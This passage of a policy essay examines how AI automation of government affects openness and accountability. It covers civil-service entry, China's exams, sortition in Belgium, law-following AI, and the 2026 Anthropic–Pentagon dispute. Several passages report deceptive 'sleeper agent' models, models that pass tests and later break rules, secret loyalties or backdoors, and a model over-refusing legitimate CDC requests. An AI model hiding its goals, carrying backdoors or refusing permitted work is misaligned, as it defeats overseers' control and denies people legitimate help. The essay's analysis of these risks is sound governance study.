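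| Open competition | Anyone who meets the published requirements | The full powers of a senior post | Whoever sets the test and makes the final choice |
| Sortition | Citizens drawn at random | Usually only a right to advise | Nobody picks the individuals, but the organisers may choose the topic and the experts |

Rehiring rights bring back people who remember how to do the work without AI, which would be useful if the system failed. But they admit nobody new, and the supply of former staff runs out. A tax auditor who loses her post at 45 will probably have retired by 70. If software has done the job since she left, no younger auditors will have become eligible to return. The right must also bind the agency. If a former auditor is only allowed to apply, the agency can turn her down every time. A law could require the agency to offer her any suitable vacancy before advertising it.

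An open competition can admit people with no ties to the agency, but whoever writes the requirements can keep them out. Requiring five years' experience with the agency's own AI system, for example, would sound reasonable but exclude almost everyone who hasn't worked there.

### How many outsiders a rule would admit

In a hypothetical benefits office, 60 people hold all the posts with real authority. Each serves a single six-year term, and the terms are staggered so that ten end every year. If the law reserves 40% of the vacancies for outsiders, four enter each year, and after six years 24 of the 60 have come from outside. The number then stays at 24, because four outsiders leave and four replace them each year. If the same 60 people only rotate between posts, no outsiders enter, however often they move.

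The term limit has to cover all 60 posts together. If it covered each post separately, six of the ten people who leave every year could take the six unreserved vacancies and start new terms. The law also has to define "outsider", or an official could spend a month working for the AI supplier and come back as one. A minimum absence of several years would prevent that, but it would also delay the return of displaced staff.

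The 24 outsiders could still end up in the posts that matter least. If only five of the 60 officials can change the AI system's instructions, all 24 outsiders could be among the other 55. A separate quota for those five posts would be more valuable than a larger quota overall.

The outsiders' influence also depends on the voting rule. If the 60 officials decide important questions together by simple majority, they need 31 votes, and the 36 insiders can ignore the 24 outsiders. If they need two-thirds, or 40 votes, the insiders can't act without the support of at least four outsiders.

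### China's civil service examination

Imperial China provides the largest historical test of a route into government. It recruited elites by written examination for more than 1,300 years, and in principle men from any background could compete. According to an April 2015 draft by the economists Bai and Jia, at least two million men took each entry-level examination for about 30,000 places, so roughly 1.5% passed. Those who passed joined the gentry, which exempted them from taxes and corporal punishment. Few went on to hold office, but over 90% of the Qing dynasty's roughly 4,200 key officials had passed the highest examination.

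In September 1905, China's government abruptly abolished the civil service examinations. Reformers blamed them for the country's weakness, and Japan's victory over Russia had just strengthened the case for Western-style schools. The replacement favoured people who had studied abroad, which many gentry families could afford but most commoners could not.

In *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, Bai and Jia (2016) used differences between prefectures to study what followed the end of China's civil service examination in 1905. The government had fixed the number of places for each prefecture long before and did not adjust it for population changes, so some prefectures had far more places per person than others. People in those prefectures lost more when the examination ended. If blocked ambition leads to revolt, these prefectures should have produced more revolutionaries than others after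 1905, but not before.

In a draft paper, Bai and Jia traced the origins of 1,277 members of revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. After China abolished its civil service exam, a prefecture with one standard deviation more exam places per person (on a logarithmic scale) was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have residents who joined these groups, almost half the average likelihood over the period. It was also about five percentage points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, the year of the revolution that ended imperial rule.

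Prefectures with many places followed the same trend as others before September 1905. They were also no more likely to have joined the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, an anti-foreign uprising unconnected with the examination. This makes it less likely that they were simply more rebellious. Bai and Jia considered whether the state was weakening, whether existing degree-holders had turned against it, and whether foreign education had spread revolutionary ideas, but concluded that the evidence best fitted the explanation that commoners had lost hope of joining the elite.

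The records give each revolutionary's home but usually not his education, so Bai and Jia could not check how many had been preparing for the examination. The study also concerns the sudden loss of a route that families had spent years and much of their money trying to use. People who never had such a route may be less angry. The findings are therefore better evidence that closing a route endangers a government than that opening one restrains it.

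*A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* (Huang and Yang, 2022) argues that the civil service examination made China's emperors stronger. European nobles often deposed their rulers, who responded by sharing power through parliaments. Chinese emperors became much more secure between the seventh and tenth centuries without sharing power in this way. In a summary of the article, Huang and Yang attribute part of this security to the examination, which filled the government with officials whose positions didn't depend on land, wealth or inheritance. These officials had no independent base from which to challenge the throne.

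Huang and Yang studied 12,752 exam candidates under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). At the first two levels, a candidate's family wealth and his father's position had no significant effect on his results. At the highest level, richer candidates did worse, which Huang and Yang interpret as possible discrimination against families that could threaten the emperor. That interpretation is less certain than the finding that commoners had a real chance. Huang and Yang estimated wealth crudely, from the number of wives a candidate had, and richer candidates might have done worse for reasons other than the examiners' intentions.

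Both pairs of researchers think the examination helped the imperial system survive. This is awkward for Wu's proposal because it means a state can keep its elite open to newcomers for centuries without limiting the ruler. The examination prevented the closed, hereditary circle that Wu fears, but it did not give anyone the power to refuse the emperor.

According to selectorate theory, widening the pool of people eligible for office makes insiders more loyal, unless the ruler also comes to need more supporters. Suppose an examination raised the number of people eligible for an emperor's 100 senior posts from 1,000 to 10,000. There would then be 100 eligible people per post instead of 10, and the advantage of loyalty in a simplified model would rise tenfold. The 9,900 people without posts would also have a reason to study instead of rebelling.

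The Chinese government may still benefit in this way. Liu argues in *Meritocracy as Authoritarian Co-Optation* that the modern civil service examination wins over ordinary citizens by offering them a chance of advancement instead of redistribution. This works only while people believe the selection is inclusive and follows the rules.

An automated state would have fewer places to offer. Four posts a year are unlikely to sustain the hopes of millions of families as 30,000 places did. A leader who could control unrest with AI might also worry less about disappointing those families. The Chinese evidence suggests that rulers have had their own reasons to keep routes into government open, and automation could weaken those reasons.

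In the benefits office, the two-thirds rule would give outsiders posts the president can't do without. But if the president could dismiss all 24 and choose their successors, the outsiders would depend on him as much as the Chinese officials depended on the emperor.

### Who controls entry

Control over appointments also affects how well officials do their jobs. The minister responsible for Britain's colonies had full discretion over the choice of governors until a civil service reform in 1930 (Microeconomic Insights, *The costs of public sector patronage*). Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, combined personnel and financial records from 1854 to 1966 to study the effect of this discretion.

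While patronage lasted, governors connected to the minister were more likely to move to better-paid colonies. Once there, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less than unconnected governors. After the reform, the differences in promotion and performance disappeared. This is good evidence that the minister's discretion had caused these differences, since the connections presumably still existed but no longer brought the same rewards.

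The British reform did not open governorships to the people the governors ruled, so a fairer procedure can improve a government without making it more open. Revenue also measures performance from the empire's point of view, and colonial taxpayers may have preferred the exemptions.

Automation could hide the damage from patronage. If AI wrote the budget and collected the taxes, a badly chosen governor might do little visible harm, and a ruler could give more posts to friends. The performance gap Xu measured could then disappear even while patronage increased, so good public services would no longer be a sign that a government appointed people fairly.

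Chinese examiners made favouritism harder by having essays copied out before marking them, so that they couldn't recognise a candidate's handwriting. Removing names is even easier on a computer, but software might also match a candidate's style to her posts on social media and estimate her political views. Someone other than the ruler would have to run the examination and control the software that marks it. Alternatively, the government could set a pass mark and draw lots among everyone who reached it, which would leave examiners less room to favour candidates.

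Recent American policy has given the president more control over who enters and leaves the career civil service. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes a new class of career posts that involve making or advising on policy. People in these posts normally stay when the presidency changes hands, but they have weaker rights to notice and appeal if the government dismisses them. The first Trump administration created an earlier version, Schedule F, in 2020, and President Biden revoked it in 2021.

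The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, published the final rule in February (OPM, 2026). The president decides by executive order which posts it covers. Wagner (2026), in *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, reported in June that Trump had applied it to about 8,000 employees and given agencies a week to reclassify them as at-will employees. Opponents challenging the policy in court expect it to reach tens of thousands (Protect Democracy, *Amended Complaint*, 2026). By August, the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*, 2026).

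The change affects newcomers as well as existing staff. An analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a good-government group, found that agencies had begun advertising vacancies as Schedule Policy/Career posts, or as posts they planned to convert (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). An outsider could therefore win a fair competition and start work without the usual protection from dismissal.

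Newhouse (2026) reports in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* that the administration has also hired political appointees under another new classification, Schedule G. No regulation formally sets up Schedule G, but OPM says an executive order established it and guidance explains how to use it. Schedule G is a formal route into government for outsiders, and it lets the administration choose everyone who enters through it.

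The democratic argument for Schedule Policy/Career, as for *Trump v. Slaughter*, is that officials who shape policy should answer to an elected president. Critics quoted in Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) think the rule makes politically motivated hiring and firing easier. Rules against political discrimination and retaliation still apply, but OPM has left each agency to enforce them on itself. Employees in the new class also can't take whistleblower retaliation claims to the Office of Special Counsel, the outside body that normally handles them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*.

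Dismissed officials have only a weak route back. Under the rule, OPM lets reclassified employees keep their "competitive status", which makes it easier for career staff to move to other career posts. This status makes them eligible for a vacancy but does not oblige any agency to hire them.

These policies don't target AI work, and 8,000 people are a small part of the federal workforce. The policies matter more in an agency with 60 officials, where the few people who approve an AI system's instructions would almost certainly count as making policy. The president could then decide who got those posts and how long they kept them.

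### Citizens chosen by lot

A ruler can't fill a body with loyalists if a lottery picks its members. Belgium's German-speaking community, a small region with its own parliament, voted on 25 February 2019 to set up a permanent body of this kind, according to Carnegie UK (2026). The parliament's powers include health and education.

In Ostbelgien, temporary citizens' assemblies, drawn by lot, each discuss one topic and make recommendations. A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members chooses the topics and checks what happens to the recommendations. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that new members replace a third of the council after each assembly. Politicians must implement each recommendation or formally justify their refusal (Velghe, Gebauer and colleagues, *Sustaining Influence*).

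How often politicians adopt the proposals depends on what counts as adoption. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens’ Assemblies*, classified 44 recommendations from the first two assemblies, on care and inclusive education:

| Politicians' response | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 8 | 18% |
| Support with minor changes | 7 | 16% |
| Support with major changes | 11 | 25% |
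| "Exists already" | 9 | 20% |
| Refusal | 9 | 20% |

Politicians supported 59% of the proposals in some form, but only 18% without changes. Some of the major changes took a proposal in a direction the citizens had not intended. Some of the fully supported proposals also matched reforms the government was already planning, so the citizens may have had less influence than even the 18% figure suggests.

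East Belgium's parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four citizens' assemblies, whole or in modified form, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy. These included seven of the 14 recommendations on care and 20 of the 45 on housing (about 44%). The housing total comes from the same group's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. The care assembly's proposals helped to bring about relatives' councils in every residential care centre and a scholarship scheme for occupations short of staff, such as nursing.

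The citizens depended heavily on the people who ran the process. Gebauer and colleagues attended the first two assemblies and saw the moderator emphasise the experts' points and largely disregard the citizens'. The permanent secretary suggested which experts to hear, and nobody asked for others. If an AI system prepared the summaries and shortlisted the experts, whoever configured it would have the same influence over every assembly at once.

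Some council members resigned after meeting an elected official whom they found "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage". Politicians then invited the council to more committee meetings, and its members felt more respected. Parliament has since gained some control over the agenda. Velghe and colleagues report that at least one topic must now come from the body where the parties set parliament's own business. They see this as a chance for citizens to influence policy earlier, but also as something to watch. The process has survived a change of government, and parliament adopted its final report on the sixth assembly in March 2026, according to *Ausschuss IV* of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community.

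Citizens in Belgium have entered government and changed some policies, but ministers don't need their consent. In selectorate theory, this means the winning coalition, the group whose support leaders need to stay in power, is no larger than before. A body chosen by lot would be a stronger check if it could block decisions. For instance, the law could require an agency to get 13 votes from a random panel of 24 before changing the rules its AI uses to choose people to investigate.

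A panel of 24 randomly chosen citizens would be hard to pack with the president's supporters. If 30% of citizens would approve anything the president wanted, the chance that they would hold at least 13 of the 24 seats is only about 1%. But if 60% would, the panel would probably approve it too, so it would be poor protection for an unpopular minority against a popular leader. The calculation assumes that everyone invited takes part. If the president's supporters accept more often than other people, they will be over-represented.

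A panel with a veto would also have to keep up with the work. The Belgian council felt overwhelmed when it had to follow up two assemblies at once, and parliament now plans for about one assembly a year. An automated agency might change its software every week, so the panel could review only a few kinds of change, and officials would have an incentive to describe important changes as routine maintenance.

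### Who will be qualified to enter

People usually learn senior jobs by doing junior ones. A caseworker who has decided thousands of benefit claims knows which medical reports tend to be unreliable and which rules claimants misunderstand. If software decides every claim, nobody new acquires that knowledge. The benefits office could then hold an honest competition for a senior job and find that only its existing officials qualify.

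Avoiding this would take more trainees than an automated agency might expect. The office has ten vacancies a year. If the work takes eight years to learn, the office needs 80 people in training at any time to produce even one newly qualified person per vacancy, which is more than the 60 officials they might replace. Producing five new candidates per vacancy would take 400 trainees. Unsuccessful candidates could apply again, which would reduce that number, but dropouts would increase it.

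While they learned, 80 trainees could decide 8,000 claims a month, or 4% of the workload in the earlier benefits example, without seeing the AI's answers. If the office chose those claims at random and also ran them through the AI, it could compare the two sets of decisions and investigate large differences. The trainees would also be ready to handle the most urgent claims if the system failed or the legislature refused to renew its authority.

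But trainees who spend eight years inside the office may no longer be outsiders when they qualify. They will know the current officials, depend on them for references and have learned to do things their way. The government could instead place trainees with a court that hears benefit appeals, or with an auditor that works for the legislature. Trainees there would see the office's mistakes without owing their careers to the people who made them.

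People are more likely to prepare for a job they have a realistic chance of getting. Taiwan once set quotas for its civil service examination according to each mainland Chinese province's population in 1948. This gave the descendants of some migrants better odds than others, until a uniform policy replaced the quotas in 1962. Xu and Adhvaryu (2020), in *The Human Capital Effects of Access to Elite Jobs*, found that better access to official jobs led people to get more education and improved their long-run economic outcomes. An automated government that advertised only a few posts a year might remove much of that incentive.

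Long odds did not deter the two million candidates in imperial China. But candidates study whatever an examination tests, which in China was mainly the Confucian classics. By the end of the system, critics complained that it ignored science and engineering. An examination for the benefits office could give candidates 50 past decisions, some with planted errors, and ask them to find the mistakes without the AI's help. Someone who had only ever approved the software's recommendations would probably do badly.

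Preparation also has to be affordable. In the 2015 draft, Bai and Jia cite an estimate that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to support one candidate for the lowest examination, and that only 30–40% of households had more than that. An unpaid eight-year apprenticeship would exclude many people in the same way, including most of those who had lost their income to automation. The 80 trainees would therefore need salaries, which a government that had automated to save money might be tempted to cut first.

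AI could shorten outsiders' training. They might practise on thousands of old claims, with software explaining the relevant law and answering questions at any hour. This would weaken the advantage of people already inside the office, if outsiders could get the files with claimants' personal details removed. Trainees who studied only the AI system's past decisions would learn to agree with it, so they would also need claims that people decided before the system arrived and decisions that a court later overturned.

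## Who enforces the rules when fewer people carry out orders

Suppose a law requires a benefits office to get 13 votes from a citizens' panel before it changes the rules its AI follows. The panel votes no, and the president calls the engineers and tells them to make the change anyway. The panel's veto protects claimants only if the engineers refuse or somebody can punish the president for giving the order. The other safeguards have the same weakness. A term limit takes effect when guards, clerks and generals stop obeying the old president, and a disclosure law works only if someone can force a minister to publish.

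### Why leaders obey rules they could break

A head of government has no superior to enforce the constitution. Political scientists call a rule self-enforcing if the leader obeys it because other people's reaction to a violation would leave him worse off. The victims usually can't punish him enough on their own, so people who haven't yet been harmed have to join them.

Suppose a ruler wants to take land worth 60 from a country's farmers. The farmers and the traders can stop him only if they act together, by withholding taxes and closing the ports. Resistance costs each group 10. The ruler offers the traders 10 to stand aside. If they accept, the farmers will not defend them later, and the traders see a 50% chance that the ruler will then take 60 from them too. Standing aside therefore leaves them 20 worse off on average, while joint resistance costs them only 10. They resist, and a ruler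 who foresees this leaves the land alone.

A constitution helps by settling in advance what counts as a violation. Without one, the ruler could tell the traders that this was a tax dispute with a few farmers.

Now suppose that automated ports and tax systems keep running during a strike, so joint resistance succeeds only with probability *p*. If it fails, the traders have paid 10 and still face the later threat, which costs them 30 on average. Resisting is better for them only if

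10 + 30(1 − *p*) < 20, which simplifies to *p* > 2/3.

If resistance had a 60% chance of success, the traders would still take the ruler's money. The farmers would fight at any chance above one in six, because they stand to lose 60, but they can't win without the traders. In this example, the two groups stop cooperating long before machines make resistance hopeless.

Officials face the same choice. A general who receives an illegal order has to guess whether the police chief will refuse too. Forethought thinks South Korean commanders who refused orders in the 2024 crisis probably prevented something much worse. If software can do the general's job, refusing ends his career and delays the ruler only briefly. If the order goes straight to the software, he may not hear about it until it is too late to refuse.

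Rules are also more likely to hold if they give real power to someone other than the leader. A constitution might require the defence minister to come from a rival party. While soldiers take the minister's orders, that rule gives the rival party control of part of the army. But if autonomous weapons accept commands only from someone with the president's digital key, a minister without that key can't command them. To have the same effect in an automated army, the constitution would have to give the minister a key.

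When a party has filled the state with its own people, an election can remove the party from power but leave those people in their posts. Poland's Law and Justice party lost its majority in October 2023 after eight years in power, and left government that December. Its ally Andrzej Duda remained president, with a veto that the new government lacked the votes to override, and judges chosen by the party still sat on the constitutional court. The new ministers could at least give orders to the staff they inherited. In an automated ministry, they would also need the passwords to the systems that do the staff's work.

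### Building refusal into the software

If people are no longer in a position to refuse illegal orders, perhaps law-following AI could be. Such a system is designed to refuse instructions that break the law, even those from its own operator. Forethought supports the idea because making AI obedient doesn't solve the problem. An AI that perfectly served someone staging a coup would be catastrophic.

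AI systems might refuse illegal orders more reliably than people in one respect, because a thousand copies of one system will probably all respond to the same order in the same way, whereas a general doesn't know what the police chief will do. But the copies will also make the same mistakes, so an argument that persuades one of them to carry out an illegal order will probably persuade the rest.

Forethought lists several questions that the proposal leaves open, including which laws an AI should follow, how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them, and where the law should require such systems. Part of the answer to the second question is that the system should weigh the harm of obeying an unlawful order, *H*, against the cost of refusing a lawful one, *C*. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that an order is unlawful, it should refuse when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*,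 or

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

An order to freeze an opposition party's bank accounts a week before an election could wait a day for a judge's review with little harm if it were lawful, so *C* might be 1 and *H* 99. The system should then refuse if the chance that the order is unlawful exceeds 1%. For an order to shoot down an incoming missile, *C* might be 90 and *H* 10, so the system should refuse only if that chance exceeds 90%. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and a president who wanted compliance would describe every order as urgent.

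A law-following system also gives no protection against a ruler who changes the law first. Most presidents who tried to outstay their term limits did so by seeking a constitutional amendment. A law-following AI would have helped draft the amendment and obeyed the president for as long as the new text allowed. Forethought suggests a narrower rule, that AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. This rule might cover some lawful power grabs, but the AI would have to judge whether a change was legitimate as well as legal, which Forethought concedes would be hard.

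Developers could adopt such rules without waiting for a legislature. AI companies write documents, called model specs or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. Forethought wants these documents to forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and to forbid those that do AI research from inserting a secret loyalty into the next generation.

Writing a rule for a model doesn't show that the model will follow it. Forethought wants several independent groups to try to make each model break its rules, but a model could pass these tests and still break the rules when it mattered. Researchers have already built demonstration "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Forethought also thinks existing methods of measuring qualities such as lawfulness and resistance to manipulation are inadequate. Nobody can yet responsibly assume that models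 will refuse the orders that people used to refuse.

### Several approvals for one order

A government could also keep a few humans in the chain and require several of them to agree. Forethought suggests this for autonomous weapons, along with geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in certain places. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs these weapons in the United States, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

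Suppose five officials consider every order to use armed drones inside the country. Each approves 95% of lawful orders and 70% of unlawful ones, and they decide independently.

| Approvals needed | Lawful orders that pass | Unlawful orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 17% |
| 3 of 5, with officials who approve only 30% of unlawful orders | 99.9% | 16% |

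Requiring all five officials to agree stops most unlawful orders, but it also stops nearly a quarter of lawful ones. Five better officials deciding by simple majority stop just as many unlawful orders and let almost every lawful one through. How the government chooses the officials therefore matters more than how many there are. If the president can dismiss them and appoint his friends, all four figures in the last column rise to nearly 100%.

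The drones' software would have to enforce the rule by blocking any launch without enough digital signatures, because an operator could ignore a rule that was only a written policy. The engineers who can change that software would then need a similar rule.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, after a disagreement over what the military could do with the company's system, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms had always ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret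 clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while those limits were in force.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. It argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI can now do, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

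The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either blacklist it or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

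Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

A few days later, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the detailed case in a memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused the company of demanding a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive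 had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

Anthropic had much less control than the word "veto" suggests. The two limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. If the Pentagon had broken either promise, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from news reports.

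### Two courts, two answers

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth had relied on concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the court found no sign that Anthropic was one. It noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

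The Pentagon had also used a second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered that law separately and ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

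The majority also found no retaliation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it after it published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, the company lost its business because it refused a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. At the hearing in May, she had called the blacklisting "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

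On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

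### Who decides what the law means

These rulings show how hard it would be to build a law-following AI. Two federal courts looked at much the same events within a month and disagreed about whether the government had violated the First Amendment. Such an AI, deciding on 26 September whether it could lawfully help an agency remove Claude, would have found credible legal authority for either answer.

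If the president's lawyers decide which orders are lawful for the AI to carry out, it will refuse only those the president already thinks are illegal. If the developer decides through training, a private company takes on the role of a court without official authority. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they take months, and the AI may have to act within seconds. A system could reasonably carry out clearly lawful orders, refuse those a court has already forbidden, and refer doubtful orders to a judge before acting when the matter is serious. It would still have to recognise which orders are doubtful, which would be difficult if a minister had disguised them.

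The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another problem for law-following AI in the United States. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, a supplier that trained its model to refuse unlawful orders might also be a supply-chain risk. The supplier could answer that the majority was concerned with functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, and that no contract authorises an illegal act. But that answer only helps if somebody other than the Pentagon decides what is illegal. Congress could remove most of the doubt by requiring government AI to follow the law, because refusing unlawful orders would then be something the government itself had required.

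### Replacing a system that refuses

A government could simply get rid of an AI that refuses its orders. Federal agencies dropped Claude quickly. The agency that manages federal employment blocked access on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, whose contractors had built Claude into their own products, gave itself 180 days. By comparison, replacing even a few thousand experienced officials would take years.

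Having several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for armed forces, makes it easier for a government to find one that will agree to an abusive use. Hegseth cited other suppliers as his reason for not needing to compromise with Anthropic. If each supplier independently has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive use, the chance that at least one agrees rises from 20% with one supplier to 67% with five.

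The same five companies could be a strong check if the law required more than one of them to accept an order. If two suppliers' systems both had to accept an order before a weapon could fire, the abusive order would go through only 4% of the time. Lawful orders would also fail more often, so this requirement makes sense only for a few very dangerous powers.

When the government punishes a company, its rivals can defend it or take its business, like the traders in the opening example. According to a press article in the court record, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the deal's reported safety measures were "safety theater". But according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief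 supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Several technology trade associations, retired officers and 149 former judges also filed in support. Forethought would like AI researchers to organise for this purpose. They could individually pledge not to work on certain uses, and their employers would have to listen because they pay so much to keep them.

Anthropic's example may discourage other companies anyway. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage to the company's reputation, noting that investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion. A smaller supplier could not count on that kind of investor confidence.

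A supplier is harder to replace when its product is much better than its rivals', at least until a competitor catches up. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on a new model, Mythos, which it was offering for cyber defence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began to use it while the government was still arguing in court that nobody could trust the company. The government could instead try to force the company to cooperate, as Hegseth had threatened to do, or retrain a model it already held until the refusals stopped.

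### Should a company have a veto?

The democratic objection to Anthropic's position is serious. Nobody elected Amodei, and if one company can forbid autonomous weapons because it thinks they are unsafe, another can forbid weapons for an ally it dislikes. A future supplier with no real competitors could set the country's defence policy through its terms of service. The arrangement Michael described, in which officers would have to telephone a company during an operation, would make this worse.

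The usual reply is that refusing to sell something is different from forbidding it. Anthropic offered to leave, the Pentagon could buy from others, and the California court confirmed its right to do so. That reply is convincing while alternatives exist, but weakens as one company pulls ahead of its competitors. And while alternatives exist, a company's refusal gives the public very little protection, because the surveillance or the autonomous weapon would run on someone else's model.

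Congress could address both problems by banning the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The ban would bind every supplier and every agency, and voters can remove the legislators who pass it. Amodei has called for regulation that covers all the leading American AI companies. Forethought thinks such rules are realistic because Congress has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, and adding a provision to one of these is easier than passing a separate law. But a president may still disobey the law, and then it would again matter whether suppliers and engineers refuse to take part.

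### The price of restraint in war

Military commanders have reason to worry about software that refuses requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nobody in the court record thought it had acted maliciously. But the same mistake in a battle could kill people.

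Judges have taken this worry seriously. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the blacklisting after weighing the financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Anthropic answered the fear of sabotage by showing that a deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they use it. But Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said at the hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". A military that needs a new model every few months still depends on the company that trains it, even if the current model can't change.

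How much a restraint hampers the military depends heavily on its type. Geofencing that keeps armed drones away from the country's own cities barely affects its ability to fight a foreign enemy. A ship that needs five approvals before it can fire at an incoming missile might be sunk while waiting for them. The two limits that Anthropic insisted on fall between these extremes. If Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, the limit on that use hampered the military little. But Claude's reliability had to be reassessed with each new model, and the Pentagon had as good a claim to make that judgement as Anthropic did.

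Even a president has a reason to accept the less burdensome restraints. He doesn't know who will hold the office next, and whoever does will inherit the same weapons and obedient software. Forethought argues that powerful people who see this could agree to limit one another while none of them has a decisive advantage.

### Faster courts and better-equipped legislatures

Courts can enforce a rule without many obedient officials only if they act before the ruler gets what he wants. The California court gave judgment exactly six months after Trump's announcement, five days before the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude was due to expire. A leader who used AI to arrest opponents before an election would need far less than six months.

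Congress received even less information. The law behind the first designation requires the defence secretary to explain his reasons to congressional committees and to conclude that no milder measure would do. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any milder measure that the Pentagon had considered. The department later admitted making procedural errors. The committees had no analysis of their own to compare with a four-page memo.

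Forethought wants to give legislators and judges training, specially built AI tools and more technical staff, and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions. It also thinks that legislative debate and judicial review may one day have to run at machine speed, but says it has no great answers for how to do this democratically. More modestly, AI could read thousands of pages of government records overnight and mark the passages a judge should examine herself, which could shorten a case without letting software decide it.

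Whoever supplies those tools must be beyond the president's control. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to provide Claude to all three branches of government through the General Services Administration, an executive branch agency. When Trump gave his order the following February, the agency suspended every Anthropic model on its AI platform the same day. Courts and legislatures that buy their AI through the executive could lose it in the middle of a case against the president.
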